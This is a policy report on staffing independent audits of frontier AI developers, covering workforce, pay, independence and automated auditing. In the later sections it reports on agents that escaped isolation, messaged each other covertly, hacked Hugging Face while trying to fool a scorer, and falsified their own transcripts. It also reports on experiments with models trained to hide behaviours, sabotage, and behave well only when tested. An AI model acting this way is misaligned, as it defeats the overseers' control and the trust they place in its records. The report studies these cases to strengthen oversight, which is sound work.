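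A law for six developers could phase in the work instead. First-year audits might check only whether a company followed its published safety framework, and auditors from other fields could help with that. Model tests could begin once enough evaluators had trained, covering a set share of releases that rises each year, as the FDA's targets did. The later stages might never happen, so the original law would need to set their dates and provide the money.

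Approval rules for auditors could create a bottleneck. Brundage and colleagues want to expand the supply of auditors quickly without lowering quality, and propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. An endorsement would help a developer avoid a firm that knew about computer security but nothing about biology. But notified bodies have rejected many medical device applications for being outside their approved scope, and in a market of three or four audit firms, only one might have the right endorsement. Letting that firm lend its specialists to the others would avoid some delays, if the accreditation rules allowed it.

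## Whether the people can be recruited

Most estimates of the staff needed for six frontier developers run from about a dozen people to a few hundred. That is tiny compared with the legal or accounting profession, but large compared with the number of people who have ever tested an unreleased frontier model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) that "the AI universe is a very small one" and that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved.

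### Skills by job

The shortage is much worse for some jobs than for others. The table gives rounded US workforce counts for 2024 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Only a small share of these people would qualify for the work or want it.

| Job | Nearest profession in the United States | What a newcomer has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who build and run tests | 1.7 million software developers, 40,000 computer research scientists | How to get a model to show what it can do, and how tests mislead |
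| Experts in biology, chemistry and cyberattack | 20,000 microbiologists, among others | What a model's answer would add to an attacker's abilities |
| Security auditors | 180,000 information security analysts | Threats specific to AI, such as theft of a model |
| Governance auditors | 1.6 million accountants and auditors | What a developer's safety documents mean in practice |
| Lawyers | 860,000 lawyers | The new AI laws |

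Engineers are the hardest to hire, because AI developers want the same people. A good programmer can learn to run existing tests fairly quickly. ARENA, a London course in AI safety engineering, takes about five weeks, and MATS, a research mentoring programme, takes about three months, though both select people who already have strong technical skills. Learning to design a test that a capable model can't pass by a trick probably takes much longer, but there is little evidence on how long.

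A microbiologist needs less retraining. She can decide which questions would matter to someone making a weapon and leave the software to an engineer. Her main obstacles are more likely to be getting security clearance and finding time away from the laboratory.

For security audits, Brundage and colleagues point to the established market in penetration testing, in which companies pay outsiders to try to break into their systems. These testers would have to learn about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Governance auditors come from the largest pool, since accountants already check whether the right person signed a document at the right time. But the big accounting firms sell consulting as well as audits, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats combining the two as a serious conflict of interest.

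The European Commission's hiring requirements suggest that it expects to retrain lawyers from neighbouring fields. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) requires legal officers to have two or three years' experience, depending on their degree, in EU digital, competition or product safety law. Applicants must know the legal problems that AI raises, but they don't need to have practised AI law.

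A broader law would require more kinds of expert. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the skills that evaluation requires. An auditor under the Illinois act, which is limited to catastrophic risk, would not need several of these.

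### How many people can do the work now

The largest published count is from a 2024 British government market study, which found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with about 12,500 employees. Assurance here means any product or service that helps show an AI system is trustworthy, including bias checks on recruitment software, data protection advice, staff training and monitoring tools for ordinary businesses. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. Someone skilled at checking a bank's loan model may never have tested whether a chatbot can help with a cyberattack, so the 12,500 isn't a count of frontier AI auditors.

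Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for regular public reports on total audit capacity and its growth. Until such reports exist, any count of the current workforce can only be a rough minimum. That minimum includes the roughly 150 to 175 people at the British, European and American public bodies, plus the staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes as small groups, mostly nonprofits. Developers' own testing teams may be the largest source of experienced people, but they aren't independent.

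A bill in Massachusetts shows how quickly a law could use up this supply. As Irwin describes it, the Mass Wins Act, which was still before the legislature in mid-November 2026, would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. If six developers each had three evaluations a year, evaluators would have to complete 18. At the British rate of 33 to 67 person-months each, this would take

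18 × 33 ÷ 10 ≈ 59 people

18 × 67 ÷ 10 ≈ 121 people

Auditing at the depth of the first AI Assurance Level would take only 16 to 31 people. The higher figure is about the size of UK AISI's whole technical staff, who are already employed. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one, and these figures support both points.

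### Hiring in Brussels, London and Washington

The AI Office has had trouble filling both senior and junior posts. Petropoulos and Reddel reported in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up in 2024. Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described applicants taking other jobs during a hiring process that lasted several months. The Office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. In mid-2026 it had more than 140, so it had probably grown by less than half as much as planned.

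It has made some strong appointments, including 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring in 2024. But its pool of candidates is limited because staff must be EU citizens and officials feel political pressure to balance the nationalities of the member states. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few AI experts have a European nationality and that many prefer the United States, London or Paris to Brussels.

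In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 contract posts to open during 2027. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants need two EU languages and must pass a computer-based selection test. The Commission may cancel or postpone the posts if the budget falls short. A machine-learning engineer who left a permanent job for one of these posts would be taking a considerable risk. Even if everyone stayed for the full six years, the Office would have to replace about seven experienced people a year.

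UK AISI grew much faster. It had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and about 90 in August 2025, a net gain of four a month. At that rate, a new supervisor could hire 45 people in 11 months and 120 in two and a half years. Its growth appears to have slowed since then, with the count still at "more than 100" in mid-2026.

Transformer also reported that the institute had about 250 staff in total in August 2025, well above the 110 to 117 that IFP's ratio of technical to support staff implied. The institute's budget therefore comes to about $352,000 per person. At that cost, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 28 people, so the lowest estimate of its staff, 13, is probably too low.

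The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Peter Wallich, a former adviser there, writes in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the institute tested "Class Approvals", which sped up hiring while keeping the normal standards for interviews and oversight. He says obstacles remained, such as rigid promotion rules and security checks that could exclude experts who had not lived in Britain for long. He also thinks hiding applicants' names, a common safeguard against bias, can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent.

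Early hires helped attract later ones. Petropoulos and Reddel report that, within three months of its founding, the institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier developers. Geoffrey Irving came from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Researchers may accept lower pay to work with people they admire, which a body with no scientific leader can't offer.

The US government has recently offered few jobs to apply for. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, marks all six of CAISI's teams as "not hiring at this time". In 2025 Lawfare found the reduced capacity of CAISI's predecessor less surprising than the cuts at its parent institute, because the previous administration had created the predecessor to pursue its own approach to AI risk. CAISI lost two directors in 2026. One was a former Anthropic researcher named Burns (The Daily Signal, *Trump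 Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The other was Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, who stayed for three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

CAISI's small size doesn't prove that qualified Americans are unavailable. But the turnover could make future recruitment harder, since a researcher who leaves a secure job wants some confidence that the centre will keep its leaders and purpose.

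### Public pay and developers' pay

| Employer and post | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, junior technologist with a master's degree | March 2024 | $65,000–$80,000 |
| AI Office, range in job postings | Autumn 2025 | $55,000–$120,000 |
| CAISI, AI research scientist | December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 |
| UK AISI, technical programme manager | August 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$193,000) |
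| AI company, new PhD | After July 2025 | About $390,000 |
| AI company, senior researcher | After July 2025 | About $976,000 or more |

The last two rows are calculated from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. According to that paper, total pay for new PhDs at AI companies is often twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and for senior researchers it is five times the cap or more. The calculation uses a cap of $195,200, the top of the pay range for the CAISI post in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Total pay usually includes shares, which could end up worth much more or much less.

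UK AISI adds a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level in the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. The institute placed the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff.

But even with the allowance, the institute's maximum pay is about the same as CAISI's in dollars. Tax also narrows its advantage over Brussels. After income tax and national insurance, £145,000 leaves roughly £89,000, or about $118,000, while EU staff pay little tax on salaries of up to $120,000. Pay therefore explains only part of Britain's better record. Faster hiring, open nationality rules and well-known colleagues probably matter at least as much.

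No public body in the table comes close to matching a developer's pay, so public bodies have to offer something else. The Federation of American Scientists suggests the freedom to choose and publish research, and reports that many leading industry researchers have sought university posts at much lower salaries to get it. CAISI became less attractive to such researchers when it stopped publishing.

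### How much expertise the work needs

In March 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Marketplace's *First stop on the road to regulating AI?* that plenty of AI safety jobs don't require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics. He said testers mostly write prompts in plain text and don't need "very, very rare elite-tier qualifications". Brundage and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They say auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, as well as further specialists for subjects such as biological weapons.

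Clark's description suits a tester who tries to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, where persistence and imagination help more than a degree. It also suits much of the routine work in an audit, such as running an existing set of questions, sorting answers with a clear marking guide or comparing release dates with signatures.

It fits less well with the tests that have become important since 2024. A model may now spend hours attacking a simulated network. If it fails, someone has to work out why, and a wrong answer could lead the evaluator to call a dangerous model safe. Designing the test, interpreting a strange result and signing the final opinion all require the expertise that Brundage and colleagues describe.

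Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because auditors can't examine a role that none of them understands. This is a good reason not to send only accountants, but a narrow audit probably doesn't need every role. For example, an auditor who checks whether a company followed its release procedure doesn't need a colleague who can design computer chips.

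The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Clark expected a surplus of workers to take a few years to appear, so he was not claiming that recruitment would be easy. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical tasks under a qualified lead auditor. Their second assurance level implies about 17 full-time people for six developers. Assuming, for illustration, that trained newcomers could do half of that work, the audits would need only about nine experts.

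### What the proposed remedies would do

Fees charged to developers could fund very high salaries. Even at $1 million per person, 120 supervisors would cost less than 0.1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported combined revenue. Fees helped the FDA hire drug reviewers, but a fee-funded AI agency still couldn't pay more than the cap on the ordinary federal pay scale unless Congress also changed the pay rules.

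The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a special hiring authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts". It blames slow hiring, pay caps and rules that make officials sell their investments, so higher salaries alone would address only one of the three problems. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federally funded research centre that would sit outside the civil service and could recruit on terms closer to industry's. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up, so a new one would not help with a law that takes effect next year.

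Higher pay also does little at first to increase the total supply of evaluators. If an American agency doubled its salaries, many of its first applicants would probably come from METR, UK AISI and similar bodies. Transformer found that at least two people had moved from the AI Office to UK AISI in 2025, and that one of the AI Office's best-known safety hires had come from UK AISI. These moves don't increase the number of evaluators, though they may put people in jobs that suit them better.

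Temporary posts can attract people who would never join the civil service permanently. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI has also offered guest researcher arrangements, described in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Universities are a safer source of these recruits than developers, because a researcher on loan from a developer would have to examine her employer or its rivals.

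Brundage and colleagues see academic researchers, including graduate students, as a large pool of people with many of the right technical skills. They suggest extra training as part of their proposed accreditation programme, whose first tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Accreditation sets out what a microbiologist or an accountant needs to learn and gives employers some evidence that she has learned it, though it doesn't create experts by itself. In 2025 the British government announced plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance, as groundwork for a possible professional certification. Certification would be more useful for governance and security auditors, whose methods are fairly settled, than for evaluators, whose tests may be out of date within a year.

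Shared pools suit specialists who work only briefly on each audit. In the Massachusetts example, 18 evaluations a year at three weeks each would occupy little more than one full-time biologist, and three or four biologists with clearances and part-time contracts could cover the busy periods. A pool would help less with test engineers, who have to work on the same software throughout the year.

A law could also start with government evaluators and hand the work to private firms later. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she is preparing a bill that would do this. The plan is sensible in principle, but it would begin with a federal centre that was not hiring in the autumn of 2026.

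### Hiring from developers and losing staff to them

The people who best understand AI developers' systems have often worked for a developer, and many own shares in it. Those who leave a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding all shareholders would leave too few auditors, so they would bar only lead auditors from holding direct stakes in the company under audit and require others to disclose their shares. If a long waiting period would exclude too many recent employees, they would let those people join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task.

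This is a reasonable compromise, but the lead auditor may depend on the former employee to explain the most difficult evidence. Having someone without shares sign doesn't remove that dependence. A second specialist could check the most important findings, but that would use more of the scarce expertise the compromise was meant to save.

Evaluators who have never worked for a developer still depend on developers for access and future contracts. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". In other industries, auditors often treat getting 10% or 15% of revenue from a single client as a threat to independence. A firm that audited all six frontier developers and did nothing else would get an average of about 17% of its revenue from each, which exceeds both limits. Caroline Siegel-Singh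 of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would remove the direct payment, but developers would still control access unless the law guaranteed it.

Embedded evaluators, like bank supervisors, also risk cultural capture. Irwin reports that six METR staff were due to receive employee-style access at a developer. Chiodo worries that auditors who join a developer's staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them.

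Contact with outside evaluators can be risky for developers' employees too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed their account. If employees become afraid to talk to evaluators, an audit will take longer and find less, however many qualified people the auditor has hired.

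## Whether AI tools reduce the staff needed

AI systems already do part of an evaluator's work. If they could do most of it, the shortage of qualified people would matter much less. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, makes a related argument about the cost of complying with a law.

They expect AI agents to take over more of the compliance work people do at a computer, such as testing a model, watching for incidents, writing transparency reports and answering regulators' letters. Complying with a given rule would then cost less, even if the rule stayed just as strict. A legislature that fears regulating too early could pass a law now and delay its start until the tools have made compliance cheap.

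O'Keefe and Frazier call this kind of clause an "automatability trigger". Their sample bill would restrict the export of models that could help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the commerce secretary found that an automated system could tell which models the bill covered. The system's false positive and false negative rates could not exceed 1% each, and it could cost no more than $10,000 per model. These numbers are illustrative.

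A trigger like this could be very hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and find that it caught them all, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Far fewer than 300 such models exist, and building more would be reckless. The secretary would also need evaluators to check the tool, which would occupy scarce staff before the tool saved any. O'Keefe and Frazier concede that the danger might arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would take effect too late.

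### Savings for the company and savings for the auditor

Most of the paper concerns the regulated company's costs, not the auditor's. A developer that uses AI to write its quarterly risk summaries saves its own staff time, but not the time of the official who reads them. The official may need more time if the summaries get longer because they are easier to write.

O'Keefe and Frazier think regulators could automate some of their own work too, for example by letting an AI system answer companies' requests for guidance. They also suggest that regulators might inspect a company less often if it properly used an approved compliance tool. Somebody would still have to approve the tool and check that the company was not feeding it incomplete information.

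Some compliance work and delays would stay the same however good AI tools became. An AI agent can't guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period that the law fixes at six months. The Illinois act also lets developers limit copying, and an auditor under such limits could use an AI tool only with the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse material too sensitive for the auditor to see and give her a summary. This could widen her access, but she would have to trust the summary without being able to check it against the original.

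### Experiments with automated auditors

Several experiments have measured how well AI agents do audit work, and the main ones come from Anthropic or researchers linked to it. Typically, the researchers train a model to misbehave in some way and test whether an AI agent can find out how. Because they know the answer, they can calculate the agent's success rate.

Anthropic built its first auditing agents in 2025, partly because human auditors vary in skill. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it "near-impossible" to recruit enough experts for a statistically meaningful experiment, whereas many copies of an agent can start from the same point and work in parallel. According to *Automated auditing*, an unofficial summary of the work, an agent that wrote tests for a particular behaviour could tell models with a planted behaviour from models without one 88% of the time. Another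 agent, which held conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, found seven of ten planted behaviours. Neither success rate measures how long a person would need to check the agents' findings.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The attempt counted as a success if another AI system judged any of the ten to be right.

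The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts at once. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest, which reduced the rate to 22.3%. The extra tools helped least with models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. A newer and larger model would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but the models under audit are becoming more capable too.

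Even the 58% success rate would leave people with a lot of work. An auditor of a real model doesn't know the answer, so she would have to investigate all ten guesses. If each took half a day, she would need a week to check one attempt, and in 42% of attempts every guess would be wrong.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) measured what a person adds to an automated audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of its exchanges with the models, along with scores and summary reports. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and judged all five correctly.

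The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Reading all 2,100 at ten minutes each would have taken him 350 hours, or nearly two person-months. The agent therefore saved almost all the reading, though someone still had to build it and choose what it tested.

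The test was also easy in one respect, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did. But it was unusually hard in another, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught all three saboteurs alone if the harmless models had behaved normally.

### Three investigators and 1,200 agents

The best independent evidence comes from an investigation of a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models when AI agents running on them got around the controls that kept them off the internet. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

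OpenAI let three outsiders, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received hacking tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

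Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, which comes to 18 person-days, or about 0.9 person-months. They also wrote and revised several drafts elsewhere, and published their report on 26 August. If all three worked full time for the four weeks from the agreement with OpenAI to publication, the total was about three person-months.

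The evidence was far too long for three people to read, so a human team would have read only a sample. There were about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged two million tokens, or 1.5 million words, reading every transcript once at 250 words a minute would take 130,000 hours, or a year's work for about 72 people.

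Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, did most of the analysis. They searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records, and estimated when each action happened. They also checked whether the evidence was complete by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that sent them. They traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced each one, and identified the probable sender of another six.

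This analysis used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At IFP's figure for the cost of a federal technical employee, that would pay for about 11 person-months, several times as much as the three investigators worked. The $400,000 is also within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole audit at their first assurance level, so an auditor who had to buy this much computing might need to double her fee.

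The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. One search found that at least 20% of agents had shown interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50%. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

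Human attention was still the limiting factor. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, or more than 55 per investigator per day at OpenAI. The investigators didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the 12 searches. The AI tools let three people examine an incident that would otherwise have needed a much larger team, but the investigators checked each conclusion less than a small team normally would.

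### Work that still needs a person

Someone has to ask whether the evidence is complete. On their first two visits the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They suspected that much was missing, and a later check by OpenAI found that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. They asked for more, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a nearly complete set. They learned only then that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an AI analyst could have missed even if it had summarised the first 285 very well.

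Interpreting the evidence can be just as hard to delegate. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

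Interviews are also difficult to automate. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to find out how the company had assembled the data. An AI system could ask the same questions, but employees might be less willing to admit a mistake to one their employer had built. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists staff interviews among the access METR considers necessary, along with the ability to run every model involved. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

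The Illinois act requires a lead auditor's signature, and a developer or the state might later dispute her report in court. She would have to explain what evidence she saw and why it supported her opinion. She could rely on a search by an AI tool if she knew how often the tool missed things and had checked a sample herself. A finding that rested on a thousand pages she had not read would be much harder to defend.

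### Auditing a developer with its own model

The investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to investigate OpenAI, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied or was deliberately misleading in its analysis. They noticed no specific lie, but weren't confident they would have detected one.

The developer also controlled how well the tool worked. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, and switched off safeguards that had kept the model from discussing cyberattacks. A less cooperative developer could slow an audit by refusing such changes, even if it handed over every document requested.

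An auditor could use a rival company's model instead. Anthropic and OpenAI have run their tests on each other's public models, which shows that developers will sometimes allow this. It would be harder with confidential transcripts, because a developer would not want to send them to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on the auditor's own computers would avoid that problem, though it might be less capable. Having two unrelated models analyse the same evidence would reveal some errors, but it would take more computing and give people more disagreements to settle.

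### More models, longer tasks and models that recognise tests

Progress in AI also gives auditors more to do. Anthropic ran audits before releasing Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, all in 2025. Models may also change more often between releases, because Anthropic has introduced an agent, A3, that retrains a model to fix safety failures with minimal human help. Each fix changes the model, and an auditor may have to check that it hasn't caused a new problem.

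Tests take longer to build as models manage longer tasks. UK AISI's simulated network attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours, so an evaluator who pays three experts to attempt such a task to measure its difficulty would need 60 hours of their work. If the task length doubled three times, to 160 hours, three attempts would take 480 hours, or about 2.7 person-months. An AI tool can't replace these experts if the purpose is to measure how long people need. Longer tasks also produce longer transcripts, as they did at OpenAI.

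A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, one saboteur model wrote in its reasoning that a request could be real or a test, and that refusing it might earn trust for later sabotage. Evaluators therefore have to make tests resemble ordinary use. Anthropic has measured how easily its audit transcripts can be distinguished from real ones, and has tried giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments. An outside auditor would have to get such resources from the developer.

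The staffing formula's invented example for models shows how these changes could offset the savings. The first row of the table is the original example. For the last two rows, suppose that only people can do 10 of the 30 person-months of work, and that AI tools do the rest.

| Reviews a year | Person-months per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 72 |
| 24 | 15 | 36 |
| 48 | 15 | 72 |
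| 96 | 15 | 144 |
| 24 | 10 | 24 |
| 72 | 10 | 72 |

Halving the time per review saves 36 people, but doubling the number of reviews brings the total back to 72. Even if tools did two thirds of every review and took no staff time to run, tripling the number of reviews would cancel the saving. The table excludes the example's other 18 staff, who include test builders, and more test builders might be needed.

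AI tools would also first replace the people who are easiest to hire. In the earlier illustration for second-level audits, tools that took over the newcomers' half of the work would cut the team from 17 people to about nine, all of them experts. Newcomers would then lose much of the routine work that might have made them experts.
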